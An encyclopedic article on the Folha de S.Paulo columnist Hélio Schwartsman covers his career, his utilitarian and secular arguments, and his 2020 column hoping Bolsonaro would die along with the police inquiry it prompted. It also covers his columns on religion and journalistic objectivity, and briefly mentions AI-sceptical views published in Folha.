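# Hélio Schwartsman: Career and Ideas of a Folha de S.Paulo Columnist

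## Education, career at Folha de S.Paulo and books

Hélio Schwartsman (born 1965) is a Brazilian journalist who writes for Folha de S.Paulo, a São Paulo daily and one of the largest newspapers in Brazil. He studied philosophy at the Universidade de São Paulo and has worked for Folha as an editor, editorial writer and columnist. He should not be confused with the economist Alexandre Schwartsman.

Schwartsman was already a columnist in 2008, when he joined the University of Michigan's Knight-Wallace programme for working journalists. The Knight-Wallace Fellows' *Past Fellows* lists him in the class of 2008–09, with a study project on "the impact of scientific discoveries on bioethics", a subject that combined his training in philosophy with his interest in science. According to The University Record's *Knight-Wallace Fellowship given to 12 journalists*, fellows took leave from their newsrooms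 for the academic year, followed a study plan they had designed themselves and met for seminars twice a week. Each received a stipend of $70,000.

He also prompted the programme to add a visit to Brazil. The fellows used to travel to Argentina as a group, and during a trip to Moscow Schwartsman asked Charles Eisendrath, who ran the programme, why they never stopped in Brazil on the way home from Argentina. Eisendrath asked whether that was an invitation. The next year's class spent five days in São Paulo, with Folha as host and Schwartsman as guide, as Eisendrath recounts in the Journal of the Knight-Wallace Fellows' *KWF Pursues Adventure, At Home and Abroad* (2010). The visitors went to the symphony and a samba school, discussed race and inequality, and saw two hospitals, one for well-off patients and one serving a favela, which shared some of the same doctors. Craig Gilbert, one of the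 fellows on the trip, remembered Schwartsman's "imperturbable informality". Two Folha reporters, Mariana Lajolo and Claudia Collucci, were in that class.

Schwartsman has written both editorials and signed columns for Folha. Editorials are unsigned and express the newspaper's opinion, so their writer may have to argue for a position he would not defend under his own name. A column expresses only its author's opinion, and columnists are free to contradict the paper and each other. An editorial is therefore poor evidence of Schwartsman's own views, even if he is known to have drafted it. His columns are better evidence, including the one he published in 2020 about President Jair Bolsonaro.

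Schwartsman's signed column gives him room to disagree with colleagues. In *Não matarás?* ("Thou shalt not kill?"), published on 17 November 2013, he takes issue with Leão Serva, a friend and fellow columnist. Serva had argued that simple laws work better than laws that need complicated regulation. One of his examples was the Lei Cidade Limpa ("Clean City" law), which cleared São Paulo of most outdoor advertising. Serva thought simplicity was part of the reason the law *pegou* (roughly, "caught on"), as Brazilians say of laws that people obey. Schwartsman agrees with him about simple laws and the advertising ban, but objects to another of his examples, the biblical commandment against killing. He replies that Mosaic law contains as many as 613 commands, not just those on the two stone tablets. If the commandment belongs to a code of that size, it cannot serve as a model of a short law that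 needs no further rules.

The disagreement is narrow, and Schwartsman writes about it in the first person, beginning one sentence with "I agree" and the next with "I disagree". An editorial could have made the same point about Mosaic law, but it could hardly have presented it as a quarrel between friends, and it would have committed the newspaper to one side.

Editora Contexto, a São Paulo publisher, released his 304-page book *Pensando bem...* (roughly, "On second thought...") in 2016. It collects his texts under eight themes: freedom, religion, history, politics, violence, behaviour, education and science. This arrangement suits readers who want to know what Schwartsman thinks about a particular subject, such as religion. It is less useful for tracing how his opinions changed, which depends on when each piece first appeared, because pieces in this kind of collection can be much older than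 the book.

Audible released an audio edition of Schwartsman's *Pensando Bem* in 2023, seven years after the printed book and with the same eight themes. Its publicity describes him as a philosopher and Folha journalist who does not have all the answers but asks his questions with great insight. This description is promotional, but the point about not having all the answers fits his 2013 column, in which he grants most of his opponent's case and contests a single example.

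## Utilitarian and secular ethics in his columns

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results. *Consequencialismo dos Actos* (Galvão, 2024) defines its simplest version, act consequentialism, as the view that we should always do whatever has the best consequences from an impartial point of view. Impartiality means that we may not give our own interests, or our families', any extra weight.

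Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism. The textbook chapter *O debate sobre o utilitarismo* reduces the classical theory to three claims: an action's morality depends only on its consequences, consequences matter only insofar as they affect individuals' happiness, and each individual's happiness counts equally. Someone who also values knowledge or freedom for its own sake can therefore be a consequentialist without being a utilitarian.

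Ethics based on duties or rights, whose most famous defender is Immanuel Kant, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result. Most readers see Kant's ethics as fundamentally opposed to consequentialism, according to *O consequencialismo kantiano de David Cummiskey na fórmula da lei universal* (Yamamoto, 2020), though Cummiskey has tried to combine the two. If five patients will die without transplants and a healthy visitor's organs would save them all, a surgeon who counts only lives should kill the visitor. A Kantian would object that it is wrong to use the visitor this way, however many patients it would save. Many consequentialists would also spare him, but because people would stop going to hospitals that did such things.

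Neither side's argument depends on God. Secular ethics, or moral reasoning that does not rest on religious authority, is therefore broader than utilitarianism, and a writer can accept it without being a utilitarian.

### The column on Bolsonaro's death

After President Jair Bolsonaro announced in July 2020 that he had Covid-19, Schwartsman published a column titled "Por que torço para que Bolsonaro morra" ("Why I hope Bolsonaro dies"). He wrote that the president would provide "in death the service he was unable to offer in life", as quoted by the political news site Congresso em Foco.

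That argument depends on the factual claim that Bolsonaro's absence would save lives. Schwartsman held that Bolsonaro was playing down the epidemic and sabotaging measures to contain it, and that his absence would end both. As evidence that this would save lives, he cited a study by researchers at the Universidade Federal do ABC, the Fundação Getulio Vargas and the Universidade de São Paulo. By his account, they had found that after each of the president's denialist statements, fewer people stayed at home and more people died. If the statements caused the deaths, silence would prevent some. If every life also counts equally, as the utilitarian premise holds, then one death that prevents many is the better outcome, and it makes sense to hope for it.

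Schwartsman hedged by introducing the finding with the words "a crer num estudo" ("if we are to believe a study"), so his conclusion is only as strong as the research. He also presented saving lives as the most immediate benefit, which implies that he expected others.

The prediction is easy to doubt. People die of Covid-19 weeks after they catch it, and much else changes in those weeks, so it is hard to estimate how many deaths a given speech caused. Even with a sound estimate of the harm done by Bolsonaro's speeches, we would not know what would have happened after his death. The vice-president, Hamilton Mourão, would have taken over, and he might have handled the epidemic better or much the same. Losing a president to the virus might have persuaded sceptics to stay at home, but it might also have set off a political crisis that made any health policy harder to carry out. Schwartsman's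 conclusion could still hold, since a utilitarian can act on probabilities, but he would need some reason to think the good outcomes more likely than the bad ones.

The benefits he described would have come from Bolsonaro's leaving office, so resignation or impeachment would also have brought them, with less harm. A utilitarian has to consider that difference, because the president's life and his family's grief count as much as anyone else's. In utilitarian terms, then, Bolsonaro's death could not be the best outcome, only a better one than his recovery and return to the same conduct. That may have been the comparison that mattered in a week when the president was ill and showed no sign of resigning.

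Someone who believes in duties can reject the column without disputing any of these estimates, because they think that wishing for a person's death fails to respect that person, whatever good might come of it. Schwartsman's position is easier to defend against this objection than the surgeon's would be, because he did not propose that anyone harm the president, and hoping does not affect the course of an infection.

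But publishing a hope is an act that has effects. Galvão's definition concerns what we should do, so an act consequentialist has to judge the column by the effects of printing it. It might have drawn attention to the human cost of the president's statements, but it might equally have made political debate more brutal or helped Bolsonaro's supporters present him as a victim. One can agree with Schwartsman that Bolsonaro's death would have saved lives and still think, on Schwartsman's own kind of reasoning, that he should not have published the column.

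### The police inquiry

André Mendonça, then minister of justice, announced on Twitter that he would ask the Federal Police to investigate the column, and wrote that anyone who defends democracy must repudiate it. He cited Articles 26 and 31 of the National Security Law, a 1983 statute from the last years of the military dictatorship. Article 26 covered slander and defamation of the president and other senior officials, and Article 31 allowed the minister to request an investigation.

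The Superior Tribunal de Justiça's *Habeas Corpus Nº 607921* (2020) records that his formal request relied mainly on a different provision, Article 27, which dealt with harm to an official's body or health. Schwartsman's lawyers told the court, Brazil's second-highest, that a piece of journalism could not physically injure the president, that the column was not slander or defamation either, and that their client had merely exercised his right to criticise. They added that the minister's request attacked freedom of expression and of the press.

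The police had summoned Schwartsman to testify on 26 August 2020. On 21 August the national newspaper association, the ANJ, criticised the summons, saying that any police investigation of opinions published in the press is inappropriate in a democracy. The Rio Times reported this statement along with the lawyers' case. Judge Jorge Mussi suspended the inquiry on 25 August.

Mussi held that the National Security Law could apply only if a case met two conditions. The accused must have had political motives and aims, and there must have been actual or potential harm to Brazil's territory, sovereignty, democratic system, federation or rule of law. Courts had applied this test strictly. In 2018 Mussi's tribunal had declined to apply the law to self-described anarchists accused of graffiti and arson, mostly against private banks. The year before, the Supreme Court had upheld an acquittal in a case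 of sabotage at a hydroelectric plant because it found neither a political motive nor an ordinary crime. Mussi wrote that a brief reading of Schwartsman's column, whatever criticisms one might make of it, showed neither the motive nor the harm.

Mussi found no political motive in the column, although it was about a president. The Supreme Court precedent he quoted defines political crimes as crimes aimed at the state and its institutions, and Schwartsman's target was one man's conduct in office. Mussi could therefore decide the matter without settling the larger argument about press freedom. He found that this law probably did not apply, which left open whether another might.

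The order was also provisional, suspending the inquiry only until the court made a final ruling on the habeas corpus petition. In the meantime, Mussi asked the police and the minister for information.

Other critics of the president soon faced similar investigations. *STF avalia excluir trecho da Lei de Segurança Nacional utilizado por Bolsonaro*, a 2021 report in Jornal do Tocantins, describes Schwartsman as one of the government's first targets under the National Security Law. Kanegae (2025), in a dissertation on the law's revival, writes that it had gone completely unused since the 1988 constitution and that Bolsonaro used it for political persecution between 2019 and 2021. Congress repealed it in 2021.

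### Religion and the state

Schwartsman calls himself an "ardent defender" of the secular state, but in *Santa eleição* ("Holy election"), a column of 3 October, he took issue with left-wing politicians and intellectuals who seemed to want secular elections as well (Schwartsman, 2012). Like them, he would have preferred voters to ignore a candidate's religion and views on abortion or euthanasia, which he noted were not matters for mayors or the executive anyway. However, he feared that secularism could not be extended that far.

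The distinction is sensible, because a constitution can forbid a government to favour a church but can do little about a citizen who votes for a candidate because they attend the same one. In a secret ballot, nobody would know. His separate remark about mayors is practical, since even a voter with strong views on abortion gains little by choosing a mayor on that basis.

Religious bodies in Brazil enjoy broad tax exemptions, so what a secular state and churches owe each other is a matter of money as well as principle. Supporters can defend the exemptions without appealing to faith. By 2013 at least 11 states had exempted churches from sales tax on electricity, water and telephone bills or were considering it, and Bachthold (2013) reported that the justifications ranged from religious freedom to the churches' social work. *Estado subsidia igrejas via isenção fiscal, diz economista* (Bacoccina,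 2007) reports that the economist Marcelo Neri called the exemption a kind of subsidy because churches do what the state does not. But he also said that it perpetuates religious influence in the poorest communities, which give the most in tithes.

One argument against the tax exemption for places of worship is its cost. In a 2016 article republished by IHU (2016), a Catholic university institute, Folha estimated that São Paulo's 5,734 places of worship avoided R$110 million a year in property tax, enough to build 22 nurseries. The city estimated about R$90 million. According to Insper's *Imunidade tributária contribui para multiplicação de igrejas evangélicas*, three quarters of evangelical temples would not exist without the exemption, and the evangelical bloc in the lower house of Congress would be smaller.

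Both sides can use that last figure. It is strong evidence that the exemption promotes religion, which is an objection if the state should not do so. But a utilitarian concerned with the welfare of poor neighbourhoods would need to know more than the lost revenue, including what help the missing temples had been giving and whether anyone would replace it.

Schwartsman (2011) also cited Neri's research in a column of 24 August 2011 on the growing number of Brazilians without a religion. They had made up just 0.5% of the population in the 1960s. Household budget surveys put them at 5.1% in 2003 and 6.7% in 2009, or nearly 13 million people, though he warned that mixing these surveys with census figures was risky. He also warned that not all of them were atheists or agnostics, since some were moving from one faith to another and others had put together a personal blend of beliefs.

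The figures for education supported his caution. The share of people without a religion was above average among those with less than three years of schooling (7.3%) and those with twelve years or more (7.5%), and it reached 17.4% among those with a master's degree or doctorate. Schwartsman suggested that atheists and agnostics predominated among the highly educated, while the least educated were more likely to have a vague faith outside any institution. He claimed only that the numbers were compatible with this reading, and he was right to go no further, because a count of people without a religion does not measure what they believe.

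Schwartsman expected the share to approach 15% in the following years if Brazil followed the United States, and thought it could pass 40% if Brazil followed western Europe. He did not say which path he thought more likely.

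## Science, the mind and artificial intelligence in his columns

Schwartsman used research as evidence in his columns on religion and on Bolsonaro, each time warning how far to trust it. He can also agree with a study about a problem but reject its solution. Schwartsman (2023), in *Jornalismo e objetividade* ("Journalism and objectivity"), discussed *Beyond Objectivity*, a study by Leonard Downie Jr., a former executive editor of The Washington Post, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News. Downie and Heyward proposed that journalists stop declaring objectivity as their goal, since they clearly cannot achieve it. Schwartsman agreed that objectivity is unachievable but thought journalists should keep trying to achieve it.

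Schwartsman wrote that the idea of an objective reporter never made philosophical sense, because everyone has quirks, ideological preferences and biases. He likes to joke that journalism is "the daily achievement of a theoretical impossibility". But he thinks a reporter who aims for balance and considers other perspectives will probably do better work than an activist who starts with every conclusion ready, because the effort imposes discipline even though nobody fully succeeds. He added that opinion pieces, such as his own columns, are a little different.

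Critics of objectivity reply that pursuing it can lead reporters to give a weak claim the same space as a strong one, or to mistake their newsroom's outlook for neutrality. Schwartsman's version partly avoids the first problem, because a reporter can consider a view seriously and still conclude that it is wrong. The second is harder to avoid, because people are bad at noticing their own biases.

In a 1984 psychology experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong opinions on the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. This had little effect, and those students still tended to favor the study that agreed with them. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way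 if its results had pointed in the opposite direction. These students were much more even-handed.

The experiment involved students rather than reporters at work, but its result supports one part of Schwartsman's advice more than the other. Considering other people's perspectives seems to help, while just resolving to be objective may not. An editor could drop the word "objectivity", as Downie and Heyward wanted, and keep most of the benefit Schwartsman hoped for, provided that reporters kept testing their conclusions against the other side's.

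Schwartsman also attributed much of this to money. Until recently, American publications depended more on advertising than on selling copies. Most advertisers were merchants, who want to be on good terms with everyone, and this partly protected newspapers from readers' pressure to take an ideological side. Now that news companies depend more on their customers, he argued, they have lost some of that protection. His example was Fox News, whose executives had considered hiding data from their audience for fear of offending and losing viewers.

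The example fits only loosely, because Fox News is a cable channel that sells plenty of advertising. Its executives' fears suggest that any outlet with a like-minded audience can come under this pressure, however it earns its money. Advertising can also make editors hesitate to investigate companies that buy space from them. But Schwartsman claimed only that advertising had favoured objectivity, not that it had made newspapers independent.

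Schwartsman ended by adapting Voltaire's line about God to say that if objectivity did not exist, it would be necessary to invent it. Voltaire thought belief in God helped keep people honest. Schwartsman similarly defends objectivity on the grounds that pursuing it improves a reporter's work.

### Artificial intelligence in Folha

Folha has published some strongly sceptical views of artificial intelligence from people other than Schwartsman, whose own views may differ. In a 2023 interview with the paper, the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis called it absurd to say that language models such as ChatGPT are ten times more intelligent than a human being. He argued that intelligence results from millions of years of evolution and that binary code cannot reproduce it. But evolution may explain how human intelligence arose without being the only process that could produce intelligence.

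Roque (2026), in *Hype da IA não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano* ("AI hype must not demean human thought"), made a historical argument instead. She recalled the mathematician Alan Turing's prediction that by the end of the 20th century people would no longer question whether machines were intelligent, and would forget the debate about what human thought means. She herself warned that, with the technology developing so quickly, failing to recognise the limits of our knowledge could cause great catastrophes.
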